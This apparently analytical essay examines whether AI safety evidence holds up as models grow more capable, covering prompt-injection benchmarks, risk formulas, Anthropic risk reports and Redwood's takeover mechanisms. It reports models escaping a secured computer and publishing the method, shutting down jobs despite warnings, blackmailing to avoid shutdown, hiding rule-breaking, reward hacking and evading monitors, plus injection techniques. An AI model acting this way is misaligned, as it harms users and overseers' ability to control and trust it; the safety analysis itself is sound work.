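Testers can make tests harder to recognize by making them more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or implausible replies from a simulated tool can reveal a test. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure, though it thinks models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers can detect.

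If a test copied real work perfectly, no model could recognize it, however capable. Testers can achieve this for routine tasks. It is much harder for the situations people most want to test, such as a chance for the model to steal its own weights or sabotage its developer, because these are rare in real work, so encountering one suggests a test.

Developers can also monitor real use, where there is no test for the model to recognize. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use as well as testing them beforehand. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of making tests realistic, but any harm it detects is real and may already have happened. Anthropic's January incident was not detected until August.

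## Scores and risk estimates that mix the groups

A model that recognizes a test can score better without having better tendencies. Scores can also mislead when the model doesn't recognize the test, because many of them combine properties from different groups. The Brier score, for example, combines accuracy with calibration. If one property strengthens with capability and another doesn't change, the combined score improves, and people may attribute the improvement to the property that didn't change.

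### Safety that comes from competence

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table or shutting it in a drawer would meet the request, but only the drawer is safe. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models 1,044 planning problems of this kind, chosen because other tests had shown them to be hard. The models were told that a child was near the table, but had to infer that this made the table dangerous. A program checked each plan against dangers written into the task.

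Feasibility, F, is the share of tasks on which the plan reaches its goal. Safety, S, is the share on which it does so without triggering a danger. Safety intention, I, is the share on which the plan avoids the danger, whether or not it would work. To measure intention, the program fixes the plan's mistakes as it goes. If the model forgot to open the drawer, the program opens it, lets the next step go ahead and checks whether anything dangerous happens. Across all 23 models, the results came close to

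$$S \approx F \times I$$

The 18 open-source models had between 3 and 671 billion parameters. With each tenfold increase in size, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points and intention by 4.5, which is 0.17 times as much (95% interval 0.05 to 0.34). From the smallest Llama model to the largest, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and intention from 41.4% to 52.0%.

An invented example shows what this does to the safety score.

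| | Weaker planner | Stronger planner |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Safety intention | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Safe plans that work | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Dangerous plans that work | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Plans that don't work | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The safety score nearly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.43. It would have reached 0.41 with no change in intention, so better planning accounts for almost all of the gain. The share of dangerous plans that work also rises, by about 70%. A robot that carried out every workable plan would therefore do more harm with the model that has the higher safety score, because the weaker model's failures had been preventing dangerous plans as well as safe ones.

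The formula explains 99% of the variation in safety scores, but feasibility was bound to explain a lot, because a plan can't count as safe unless it works and the models differed enormously in how often their plans worked. The formula also overestimates safety somewhat for middling planners. When measuring intention, the program skips any action that the task doesn't define, so a garbled plan can pass for a careful one. This could inflate the smallest models' intention scores and hide some real improvement with size. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the program every time, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

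"Intention" is also a slightly misleading name, since a model can fail by overlooking a danger as well as by disregarding it. Still, the score clearly measures more than planning skill. Tasks that needed longer plans were much harder to complete, but intention scores on them were only slightly lower. With up to 64 irrelevant actions added to the task descriptions, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its intention score fell by 24.4 points.

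Three proprietary models that reason before answering did much better on intention: GPT-5 scored 81.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 71.6%. Reasoning was not enough to produce these scores, since DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 56.7%, and neither was having a proprietary developer, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.3%. Size is also an unlikely explanation, because on the open-source trend a model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match GPT-5. The difference probably comes from training, as expected for a mostly neutral property.

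These results matter for forecasts because feasibility can't go above 100%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's plans were dangerous on more than 28% of tasks, but it failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4%, so better planning can add almost nothing to its safety score. The climb in safety scores with each larger model would therefore not continue past this point unless developers found a way to improve intention.

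### Safety that comes from incompetence

If a test counts only completed harm, a model can score as safer because it lacks the skill to carry out a harmful task. This is a particular problem in research on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a webpage, email or document that an AI agent will read while working for someone else.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user asked the agent for something easy, such as commenting on a post. The attacker could alter the site only by writing posts and comments, and used them to tell the agent that it first had to do something else, such as delete the user's project or change the user's email address. An AI judge decided whether the agent had been diverted from its task, and a program checked whether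 the attacker got what they wanted.

Agents began the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of tests and completed it in 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the setup. The last column below shows the completion rate divided by the start rate.

| Model | Diverted | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed, if diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
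| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence". The agents got lost, clicked on the wrong things or wandered back to the user's request. They weren't much better at honest work: on a set of ordinary tasks on the same two sites, with no attacker, they succeeded between 2% and 21% of the time. If a later model were diverted as often as o1 but finished 90% of what it started, attacks would succeed 77% of the time. (The individual figures are rough. Each model faced 84 tests, so 1.2% is a single successful attack, and o1 ran on different software from the others.)

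#### What happened as agents improved

In a second benchmark, *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in forum posts, chat messages and shared files to try to get agents to damage or steal files on the user's own computer. They later tested newer, more capable Claude models on 50 tasks where earlier attacks had worked best, and read through the results to see why some attacks failed.

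| Agent | Attack succeeded | Agent got lost or couldn't finish | Agent ignored or spotted the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 (50%) | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 17 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 | 25 |

(Ten of Sonnet 4.5's runs ended abruptly, and the published outcomes for that model account for only 47 of the 50.)

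Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 50%, but for almost opposite reasons. The older model mostly avoided harm because it got lost, and that protection was nearly gone by Opus 4.5, when attacks succeeded 83% of the time. Opus 4.6 never failed for lack of ability. In half of the tasks, it identified the planted text as an attack and kept to the user's request. No one could tell from the scores alone that the first was about to get worse and that the second depended on what Anthropic did next in training.

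Liao and colleagues also measured how much getting lost had protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet from attack. When they put the agent directly on the page with the planted instructions, the attack success rate on the same tasks rose from 50% to 100%. The 100% is partly a result of how they chose the tasks, but the gap is still large. In the full benchmark, the agent tried to steal files in about half of the tests on two of the three platforms but never succeeded, probably because theft takes more steps than deletion.

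By 2026, training models to resist attacks had replaced much of the lost protection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) reports that the original WASP attacks no longer work on recent models. The researchers had to disguise the planted text as a note from the user and choose a task that forced the agent to read it carefully. These improved attacks succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers treat as a lower limit because a better attacker might succeed more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 got the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

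Inability may still account for some of the low scores. *SIR* (2026) attacked newer agents on 50 cases from Liao and colleagues' benchmark. Attempts to steal data succeeded in 20% of cases on Claude 4.6 and 10% on Claude 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and attempts to delete or alter files succeeded more often on all three. The agents may refuse requests to send data away more often, or they may still be less able to carry them out, and the success rates alone can't show which.

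#### Perfect scores from doing nothing

A score of zero deserves the most suspicion, because an agent that does nothing also gets one. The weakest model in Vyas and Stoev's experiments forged no certificates because it never reached a verdict. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at first resisted every attack, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. To keep this hesitation from hiding its weaknesses, the researchers switched to a prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act. Hesitating over a payment can be sensible, but a user who gets tired of being asked will remove that protection by telling the agent the same thing.

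Training a model to be secure can also accidentally make it less competent. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained a Llama model to ignore instructions planted in documents. In one version, the planted instruction always came at the end of the training example, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last, which was often the user's actual request.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
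|---|---|---|
| No defense | 14.7% | 59.8% |
| Planted text always last | 0% | 15.5% |
| Planted text first or last | 1.9% | 84.5% |

A developer who looked only at attacks would choose the useless version. The version with a 1.9% failure rate gives much better evidence of real resistance, because it could do the work and still mostly refused the attacker.

Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by counting an attack as successful once it diverts the agent, which is how *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) used WASP. This score overstates the harm that today's agents would do, but it is a better guide to the harm their successors would do because it doesn't improve when a diverted agent fails to complete the attack.

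### A better model and a greater risk

Even a clean measure of a model's tendencies isn't a measure of risk. A simple estimate of expected harm multiplies three quantities:

$$H = N \times r \times s$$

Expected harm is N × r × s, where N is the number of opportunities the model has to cause harm, r is the rate at which it does something harmful when it has one, and s is the average damage when it does. Suppose a new model misbehaves a third as often per task, but people give it twice as many tasks and each incident does twice as much damage. Expected harm then rises by a third.

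This is roughly how Anthropic could call Claude Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest. The improvement in r was large. Anthropic reports that attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and that behaviors related to deception also fell by more than half. Even the early versions, which caused the worst incidents, were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. (There were exceptions. If testers showed the model a record in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to carry on.)

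The incidents show why s went up. A simulated user asked an early version to try to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It got onto the internet and sent the message, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs across the company despite a warning to be careful. A weaker model might have been just as careless, but it couldn't have escaped from the secured computer.

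As in Anthropic's comparison with a mountain guide, N rose because the model was good enough that staff used it more widely and gave it more access. So r isn't independent of the other terms, since better reliability can increase N and s. Reliability can also weaken a safeguard. In its risk assessment, Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview couldn't do much damage by quietly sabotaging safety research, in part because people still check its important work for honest mistakes. Reliability strengthens as capability grows, and Anthropic expects this safeguard to weaken as a result.

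Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but higher than for earlier models. It judged the product rather than calculating it, and it describes most of its safeguards in words such as "weak" and "moderate". An increase in risk is plausible, but the published evidence is much better for r than for N or s.

#### Averages and rare disasters

The average damage s can hide large differences between incidents. Suppose an old model causes 1,000 small incidents costing $1 each and one severe incident costing $1,000. Its successor causes 100 of the small incidents and two of the severe ones. The number of incidents falls by about 90%, from 1,001 to 102, but the total damage rises from $2,000 to $2,100. A developer who reported only the number of incidents would seem to have made great progress.

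The average harm scores in *EvoRiskBench* (2026) have a similar problem. The paper tested agents built on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and most of the averages were in a range that indicates failed or partial harm. It warns that these averages may hide individual severe cases. Counting severe incidents separately would be more useful for a forecast, even though their small number will make the estimate rough.

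### Redwood's three mechanisms

The Mythos Preview comparison mostly concerns careless behavior. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* covers a worse problem, which it calls egregious misalignment, where a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them. It gives three reasons to expect this risk to grow with capability, and they correspond fairly well to the terms of the product.

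Egregious misalignment may become more likely, which raises r. A model that can reason more without writing it down could plan a deception that its developers never see and so never train away. Redwood also expects developers to get more of their models' capability from training on long tasks, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely.

People will also give more capable models more to do. Companies keep today's models out of many high-stakes jobs because the models aren't good enough at them. Once models are good enough, running them at huge scale with little supervision will be very productive, so both N and the possible damage in each job will increase.

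Finally, a more capable model is more likely to succeed if it tries to act against its developer. It could sabotage research more subtly while appearing to do its job, or escape the developer's control. Taking power after an escape would require far more ability, because the model would have to outcompete humans. Redwood points out that this would be hard even if the developer had been completely reckless.

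Because the three terms multiply, moderate growth in each can raise the risk steeply. If all three double, the risk goes up eightfold. Redwood offers guesses for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, expressed as an equivalent chance of AI taking over.

| What the AI can do | Equivalent chance of takeover | Reduction needed to stay at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI research 3 times as fast | 0.25% | None |
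| Make AI research 10 times as fast | 5% | 20-fold |
| Fully automate AI research | 25% | 100-fold |

The last column comes from dividing Redwood's numbers. Because those numbers are guesses based on judgment, and Redwood calls them very uncertain, the steepness of the rise is more interesting than any one figure. Redwood also expects egregious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is large, because models will probably be capable of scheming before companies trust them with enough power to make scheming worthwhile.

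The claim about r is the easiest of the three to dispute. Motives look like a neutral property in most of the measurements so far, and deception fell from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview while capability rose sharply. Redwood could reply that those measurements cover only visible behavior. Hidden misalignment depends partly on whether developers can detect it, and detection weakens as models get better at concealment. An early version of Mythos Preview was substantially better than its predecessor at reasoning without writing anything down. So even if capability has no direct effect on motives, more bad motives could survive training because developers would catch fewer of them.

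### Whether falling rates can outweigh growing stakes

For ordinary recklessness, falling rates can probably offset growth in use and in damage per incident, at least for a while. *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the rate of destructive actions as 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier, a 31-fold drop. If the rate in real use fell by as much, the number of opportunities multiplied by the average damage would have to grow more than 31-fold before expected harm increased. With ten times the use and twice the damage per incident, expected harm would still be about a third lower.

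People also have some control over N and s. Anthropic urged the partners who received Mythos Preview not to use it where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse. Improvements in a model's behavior reduce risk if users follow such advice, but users can cancel the whole reduction by delegating more to the model after every improvement, and commercial pressure mostly pushes them to do so.

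The outlook is worse for hidden misalignment. A falling rate of visible misbehavior is good evidence about carelessness, because a careless model makes no effort to look careful, but it is weaker evidence about a model that may be hiding misalignment. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that a model like Mythos was almost bound to appear aligned, since it had every incentive and the ability to do so. So we can't simply apply a 31-fold drop in destructive actions to the value of r in Redwood's argument. This doesn't suggest that Mythos was misaligned, and the monitoring of its real use counts against that. A single success could also do so much damage that even a very low rate would matter, and nobody yet has a test that could measure a rate that low.

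## Arguments from good behaviour so far

People who argue that the next model will be safe usually rely on several properties, often without stating all of them. The argument fails if any necessary property fails. To check such an argument, it helps to write out every premise, including the unstated ones, and label each as strengthening, neutral or weakening as capability grows.

### Labeling the premises

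Suppose a company argues that it can safely let an AI agent change its code. The argument depends on all three premises below. The probabilities are invented, and the last row is their product, which assumes the premises are independent.

| Premise | Group | Today's agent | A more capable successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent understands what engineers ask for | Strengthening | 0.99 | 0.995 |
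| It isn't disposed to sabotage the work | Neutral | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The reviewer catches any serious mistakes it makes | Weakening | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| All of these | | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The successor understands more and is no more disposed to sabotage, but the argument for trusting it now gives a probability of 0.473, slightly worse than a coin flip. Perfect understanding would raise that probability only to 0.475.

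The premises may not be independent, but this matters less than one might expect. However they are related, the chance that all of them hold lies in the range

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all hold}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

where pᵢ is the chance that premise i holds. That gives 0.84 to 0.90 for today's agent and about 0.45 to 0.50 for its successor. An argument that needs all of its premises therefore carries over no better than the premise that erodes most.

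The 0.47 is the chance that the argument works. The agent may be safe even if the argument fails, because it might make no serious mistakes even if the reviewer would generally miss them. The company may also have a second argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments have a 90% and an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 98%, and this falls only to 90% if the first drops to 50%. But two arguments that rely on the same weakening premise can fail together, so their independence is worth checking.

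Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 contains an argument of this kind. According to METR's (2026) review of the report, Anthropic's general claims against sabotage were that its standard training was relatively unlikely to give near-future models dangerous, coherent goals, that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.

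The claim about training neither strengthens nor weakens as capability grows. The clean assessment covers only one model, so Anthropic has to repeat it for each successor. As with Mythos Preview, the assessment is good evidence only while the model can't hide its goals. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this problem, since it hoped to improve its assessments "to account for increased model subversion capabilities".

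Pessimistic arguments need the same check. The argument "Models attacked real organizations in 2026, so their successors will do worse" holds only if the tendency survives the next round of training. That premise is neutral, and there is reason to doubt it because Claude Mythos 5.1 left its sandbox less often than Mythos 5 did.

### No serious harm so far

The simplest carryover argument is that a model has not caused serious harm, so its successors won't either. This assumes that the model could have caused serious harm and that its tendencies kept it from doing so. If the model was unable to cause such harm, its record is evidence of inability, a weakening property, but people are using it to predict tendencies, a neutral one.

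A little probability shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose that before a model's release there is a 10% chance that it is disposed to cause serious harm. Let c be the chance that a model with this disposition would, within a year, have caused serious harm that people noticed. After a clean year, the chance that the model has the disposition is

$$P(\text{disposed} \mid \text{clean year}) = \frac{0.1(1-c)}{0.1(1-c) + 0.9}$$

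| c | Chance that the model is disposed to cause serious harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.08 | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% |

The 0.08 could be the product of a 20% chance that the model has the ability, a 50% chance that it gets an opportunity and takes it, and an 80% chance that people notice. None of these chances is tiny, but their product is small enough that a year without observed misbehaviour provides almost no evidence.

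A more capable model is more likely to be able to do serious damage, so its clean record is better evidence that its tendencies are harmless. But it may also be better at hiding what it does or waiting for a good moment to misbehave, which makes the record worse evidence. The most informative record would come from a model that could do serious damage but couldn't conceal it.

The central claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this was probably true for now and would become less true over time. He also pointed out that much of the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize that it is being tested.

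#### Whether the ability was there

Anthropic's training environments show that a model can have no record of cheating because it was unable to find a way to cheat. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and some of them accidentally reward cheating. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments either encouraged hacking or had weaknesses that a model could easily exploit. The environments had looked sound because older models were too weak to find these flaws, and nobody had checked them again with newer models. Anthropic has temporarily removed them from future training, so the problem is fixable, but a developer has to recheck its environments whenever its models improve.

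#### Whether anyone would have noticed

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that its monitoring would catch at least one. If the monitoring catches each attempt with probability q, the chance of catching at least one out of n is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Even weak monitoring can be effective against repeated misbehaviour. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 65% over ten attempts and 99.5% over fifty.

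This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If there is a 30% chance that the monitoring cannot detect the model's method, the chance of catching it can never exceed 70%, however often it tries. Mowshowitz argued that developers already see and tolerate some misbehavior, such as cheating on tasks, and that an early sign of something worse might look much the same. He also asked how Anthropic could be sure it would notice, when it had overlooked its models' attacks on real organizations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

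Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much more thorough search, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

This is much better evidence than a record that nobody has examined. Finding all four known incidents is also a useful but fairly weak check on the method, since a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were similar, as they all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The first scan would also have missed any misbehavior that left no sign of internet access.

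#### Yudkowsky and Christiano on early warnings

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that many alignment problems of a superintelligent AI would not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. His example was an AI that changes its behavior to look aligned and deceive its developers. A weak system can't do this well enough to gain anything. Yudkowsky added that if we know nothing else, we might guess that deception falls about midway in the order in which these problems appear. About half of the others would then first appear after deception had begun, when developers could no longer trust what they saw.

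Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expected many problems, including deception, to appear earlier in milder forms that people could study. He agreed that researchers would miss the later problems if they failed to solve deception, but thought that solving it would let them study the rest.

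The evidence so far favors Christiano on whether there would be warnings. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules and then hid what they had done, long before any model could have taken over anything, and Anthropic noticed and changed the training. Yudkowsky also more or less admitted that his guess about half of the problems is only a placeholder for ignorance. But the warnings don't show whether a fix for the mild form of a problem will work on the severe form. Training that stops a model from hiding things clumsily might make it honest, or might leave only the concealment that developers can't see.

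Neither view supports the argument from absence of harm. If Yudkowsky is right, a clean record from weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. If Christiano is right, the useful evidence is in the minor incidents, which a record of only serious harm leaves out. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

### Alignment scores that keep improving

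A better argument is that tests have found each new model better aligned than the last, so the next one should be better still. Anthropic's 2026 system cards provide some of the best evidence for it.

| Model | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Better than Opus 4.7 on most measures | Similar to the more capable Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Slightly worse than Mythos Preview | Better than most earlier models |
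| Sonnet 5 (June) | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures | Worse than recent, more capable Opus and Mythos models |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Better than Mythos 5 | Slightly worse than the less capable Opus 5 |

Three of these four models improved on their predecessors. If each model were equally likely to improve or get worse, at least three of the four would improve 31% of the time, so the direction of the changes is weak evidence by itself. Some individual improvements are more impressive. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any previous model to leave flaws in code unreported, and that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially.

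Sonnet 5 is the best evidence that capability itself improves alignment, since Anthropic found it less aligned than its more capable models from the same period. But Opus 4.8 was about as aligned as a more capable model, and Opus 5 was better aligned than one. Anthropic may also put more work into aligning its most capable models. These differences seem to come more from training choices than from capability alone.

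The overall scores also combine properties from different groups. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to believe claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. It was also less honest under pressure. On MASK, which compares what a model says with what it believes, it kept to its belief 85% of the time, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. A forecast based on the overall score would have predicted more honesty than Mythos 5 showed.

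A selection effect also tends to raise test scores, whether or not capability helps. Developers adjust a model's training when they dislike its test results and release it when the results are acceptable. This is a good reason to expect improvement as long as developers keep making the effort and their tests can still find the problems.

#### The premise that tests stay valid

Arguments from good behaviour tacitly assume that a given score means the same thing for a more capable model as for a weaker one. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky agreed that Mythos Preview probably appeared more aligned than any previous model. He compared it to a brilliant candidate for imperial China's civil service exams, who would write superb essays on Confucian ethics. "Predicting what the examiner wants to see is a capabilities problem," he wrote.

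The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show that the candidate is a fraud, since someone who truly believed in Confucian ethics would also write superb essays. The more able the candidate is, the harder it is to tell sincere belief from fraud by the score. So the test becomes less valid as models grow more capable, unless testers improve it as fast as the models improve.

This premise can fail if a model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behavior. That counts against the idea that most of the improvement is an act, though the effects could be larger in a more capable model.

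Tests can also lose their value even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Mowshowitz points out that a developer is likely to work on the measurements it knows it will publish, even if it never trains on the tests directly. Anthropic once trained a version of Opus that exploited flawed rewards, and that version still passed the company's automated alignment assessment, with a slightly better overall score. Since a model with a known fault can pass such an assessment, the results are weak evidence of a trend.

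New tests also keep finding new problems. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that models in fictional scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In a follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models into different high-stakes simulations and found four more kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabeling transcripts to influence what happened later, and coaching whistleblowers. A falling rate of blackmail would not have revealed any of these, though the experiments don't show how often such failures happen in real use.

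A test of ability can also become too easy. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident in its August assessment of its unreleased "Model 2" than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. This matters for alignment scores because people can't judge what a model's good behavior shows without knowing how capable the model is.

### The August 2026 rating change

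Anthropic's risk ratings have not followed its models' alignment scores. In 2025 Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not completely negligible, partly because the model could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. It again rated the risk very low for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Mythos Preview in April, though it considered the risk in April higher than before. In June it rated Sonnet 5's risk very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models, even though Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures.

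On August 14, Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low". The change followed disclosures that models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's own incidents were disclosed on July 30 and AISI's on August 4. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's incident when it published the new rating.

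The underlying method, as Mowshowitz describes it, adds up three kinds of risk: misalignment that people already know about, unknown misalignment that affects behavior in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind i,

$$\text{risk}_i = P(\text{it occurs}) \times (\text{expected harm if it does}) \times (\text{share of harm not prevented})$$

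Anthropic's arguments about these quantities pointed to a risk of "very low". It chose "low" because it had become less certain of the arguments. (Mowshowitz notes that the report also puts the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model at "low", so the total could hardly have been lower than that.)

Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty may look like an excess of caution, but it follows from ordinary probability. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the company's argument is sound and 4% if it has a serious flaw. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is

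$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 4\% \approx 0.3\%$$

If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 15%, the overall risk more than doubles, to about 0.7%, and nearly 90% of it now comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. These numbers are invented, but when a company estimates a very small risk, the chance of an error in its reasoning will often matter more than the estimate.

Much of Anthropic's case assumes that its models lack strong covert capabilities, and the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this were wrong. Its confidence that it would have seen severe misalignment in earlier models depends on this assumption, as does much of its confidence in its alignment tests. These lines of evidence are therefore not independent, and the assumption they share weakens as capability grows.

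The premise shows signs of weakening. In September, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" but reported that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In the same assessment, Mythos 5.1 had a better overall alignment score than Mythos 5. Both results can be accurate, and the gain in alignment is worth having, but it becomes harder to verify as models get better at evading monitoring.

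In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe a fairly light outside review of the August argument, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. Their agreement is reassuring about the reasoning, but they had no independent evidence to check Anthropic's facts against.

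### What would make these arguments sound

The argument from absence of harm needs evidence that the model was capable of causing harm. Developers can get some by telling the model to do the harmful thing in a safe setting, with its safeguards removed. If it succeeds, they know that the absence of harm in real use wasn't merely due to inability. They also need to show that real use offered similar opportunities and that people would have noticed the harm.

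It also helps to count attempts as well as harm. Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded undetected when Anthropic tested its ability to carry out covert tasks, so the fact that it hasn't secretly sabotaged anything is almost no evidence about its tendencies. A lack of failed attempts is better evidence, since a model this bad at hiding would probably have been caught if it had tried. But a model that predicts it would fail may not try, so even this evidence gets weaker as models' situational awareness grows.

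The argument from improving scores would ideally rest on a test that the model can't tell from real use. Monitoring the model's actual work comes closest. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught it working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, always to finish the user's task. Developers can also keep some scenarios away from the people who train the model, and write new ones for each release. They should run the whole assessment on models with deliberately planted faults, because a test that misses a known fault is weak evidence that there are no unknown ones.

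Where none of this is possible, an argument can still be sound if it has an expiry date. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic's 2025 conclusion about Opus 4 covered future models only within a specified scope. The August 2026 report is narrower and assesses only models that existed by July 15. Anthropic released Opus 5 after that date, so the report never covered it.

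## Arguments from understanding, gradual progress and stronger overseers

Four common arguments start with a reason to expect safety to last or improve as models become more capable. Unlike arguments from good behavior, which start with what models have done so far, these can apply even to a model that nobody has tested.

### "A smarter model understands what we want, so it will do it"

Many older stories about dangerous AI involve a machine that takes an instruction too literally. Models should keep getting better at understanding what people mean as they become more capable, which is a reason to expect them to do what people want more often.

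Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, attributes a good version of this argument to the AI researchers Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. It starts from the observation that people can usually tell whether they want something long before they can bring it about. For example, someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. If developers can teach a model human preferences at all, they can teach it preferences about things that nobody can do yet, and the model will already have those preferences when it becomes able to do them.

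The argument needs the model to understand what people want, which is a strengthening property, and to be motivated to do it, which is a neutral one. Roughly,

$$P(\text{does what people want}) = P(\text{motivated}) \times P(\text{understands} \mid \text{motivated})$$

If there is a 90% chance that a model is motivated to do what people want, raising the chance that it understands what they want from 80% to 99% raises the product of the two from 72% to 89%. Perfect understanding would only bring it to 90%. If the model has some other goal, understanding people better also makes it better at manipulating them. So the argument from understanding fails in general because, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would suggest, a model can understand people well without sharing their goals.

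The argument from understanding works much better for a model that already has the goal of helping. With better understanding, such a model will misread fewer requests, notice when a plan has a side effect the user would hate, and ask when it is unsure. Byrnes grants that a robust motive to be helpful or obedient could guide a model in many kinds of new situations. Developers train their models to be helpful, and do so fairly successfully, so better understanding combined with this goal probably explains many of the improvements that users notice.

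Understanding may also make the right motive easier to instill. Evolution could not give early humans a desire to spread their genes, because nobody had the concept of a gene. It gave them appetites for things like sugar and sex, which led to the same result at the time. A language model learns a detailed concept of helpfulness from ordinary text, and training may only have to attach a motive to it. This is the most promising link between capability and good motives, but it still depends on the training. Byrnes will say only that plans of this kind are not completely certain to cause human extinction.

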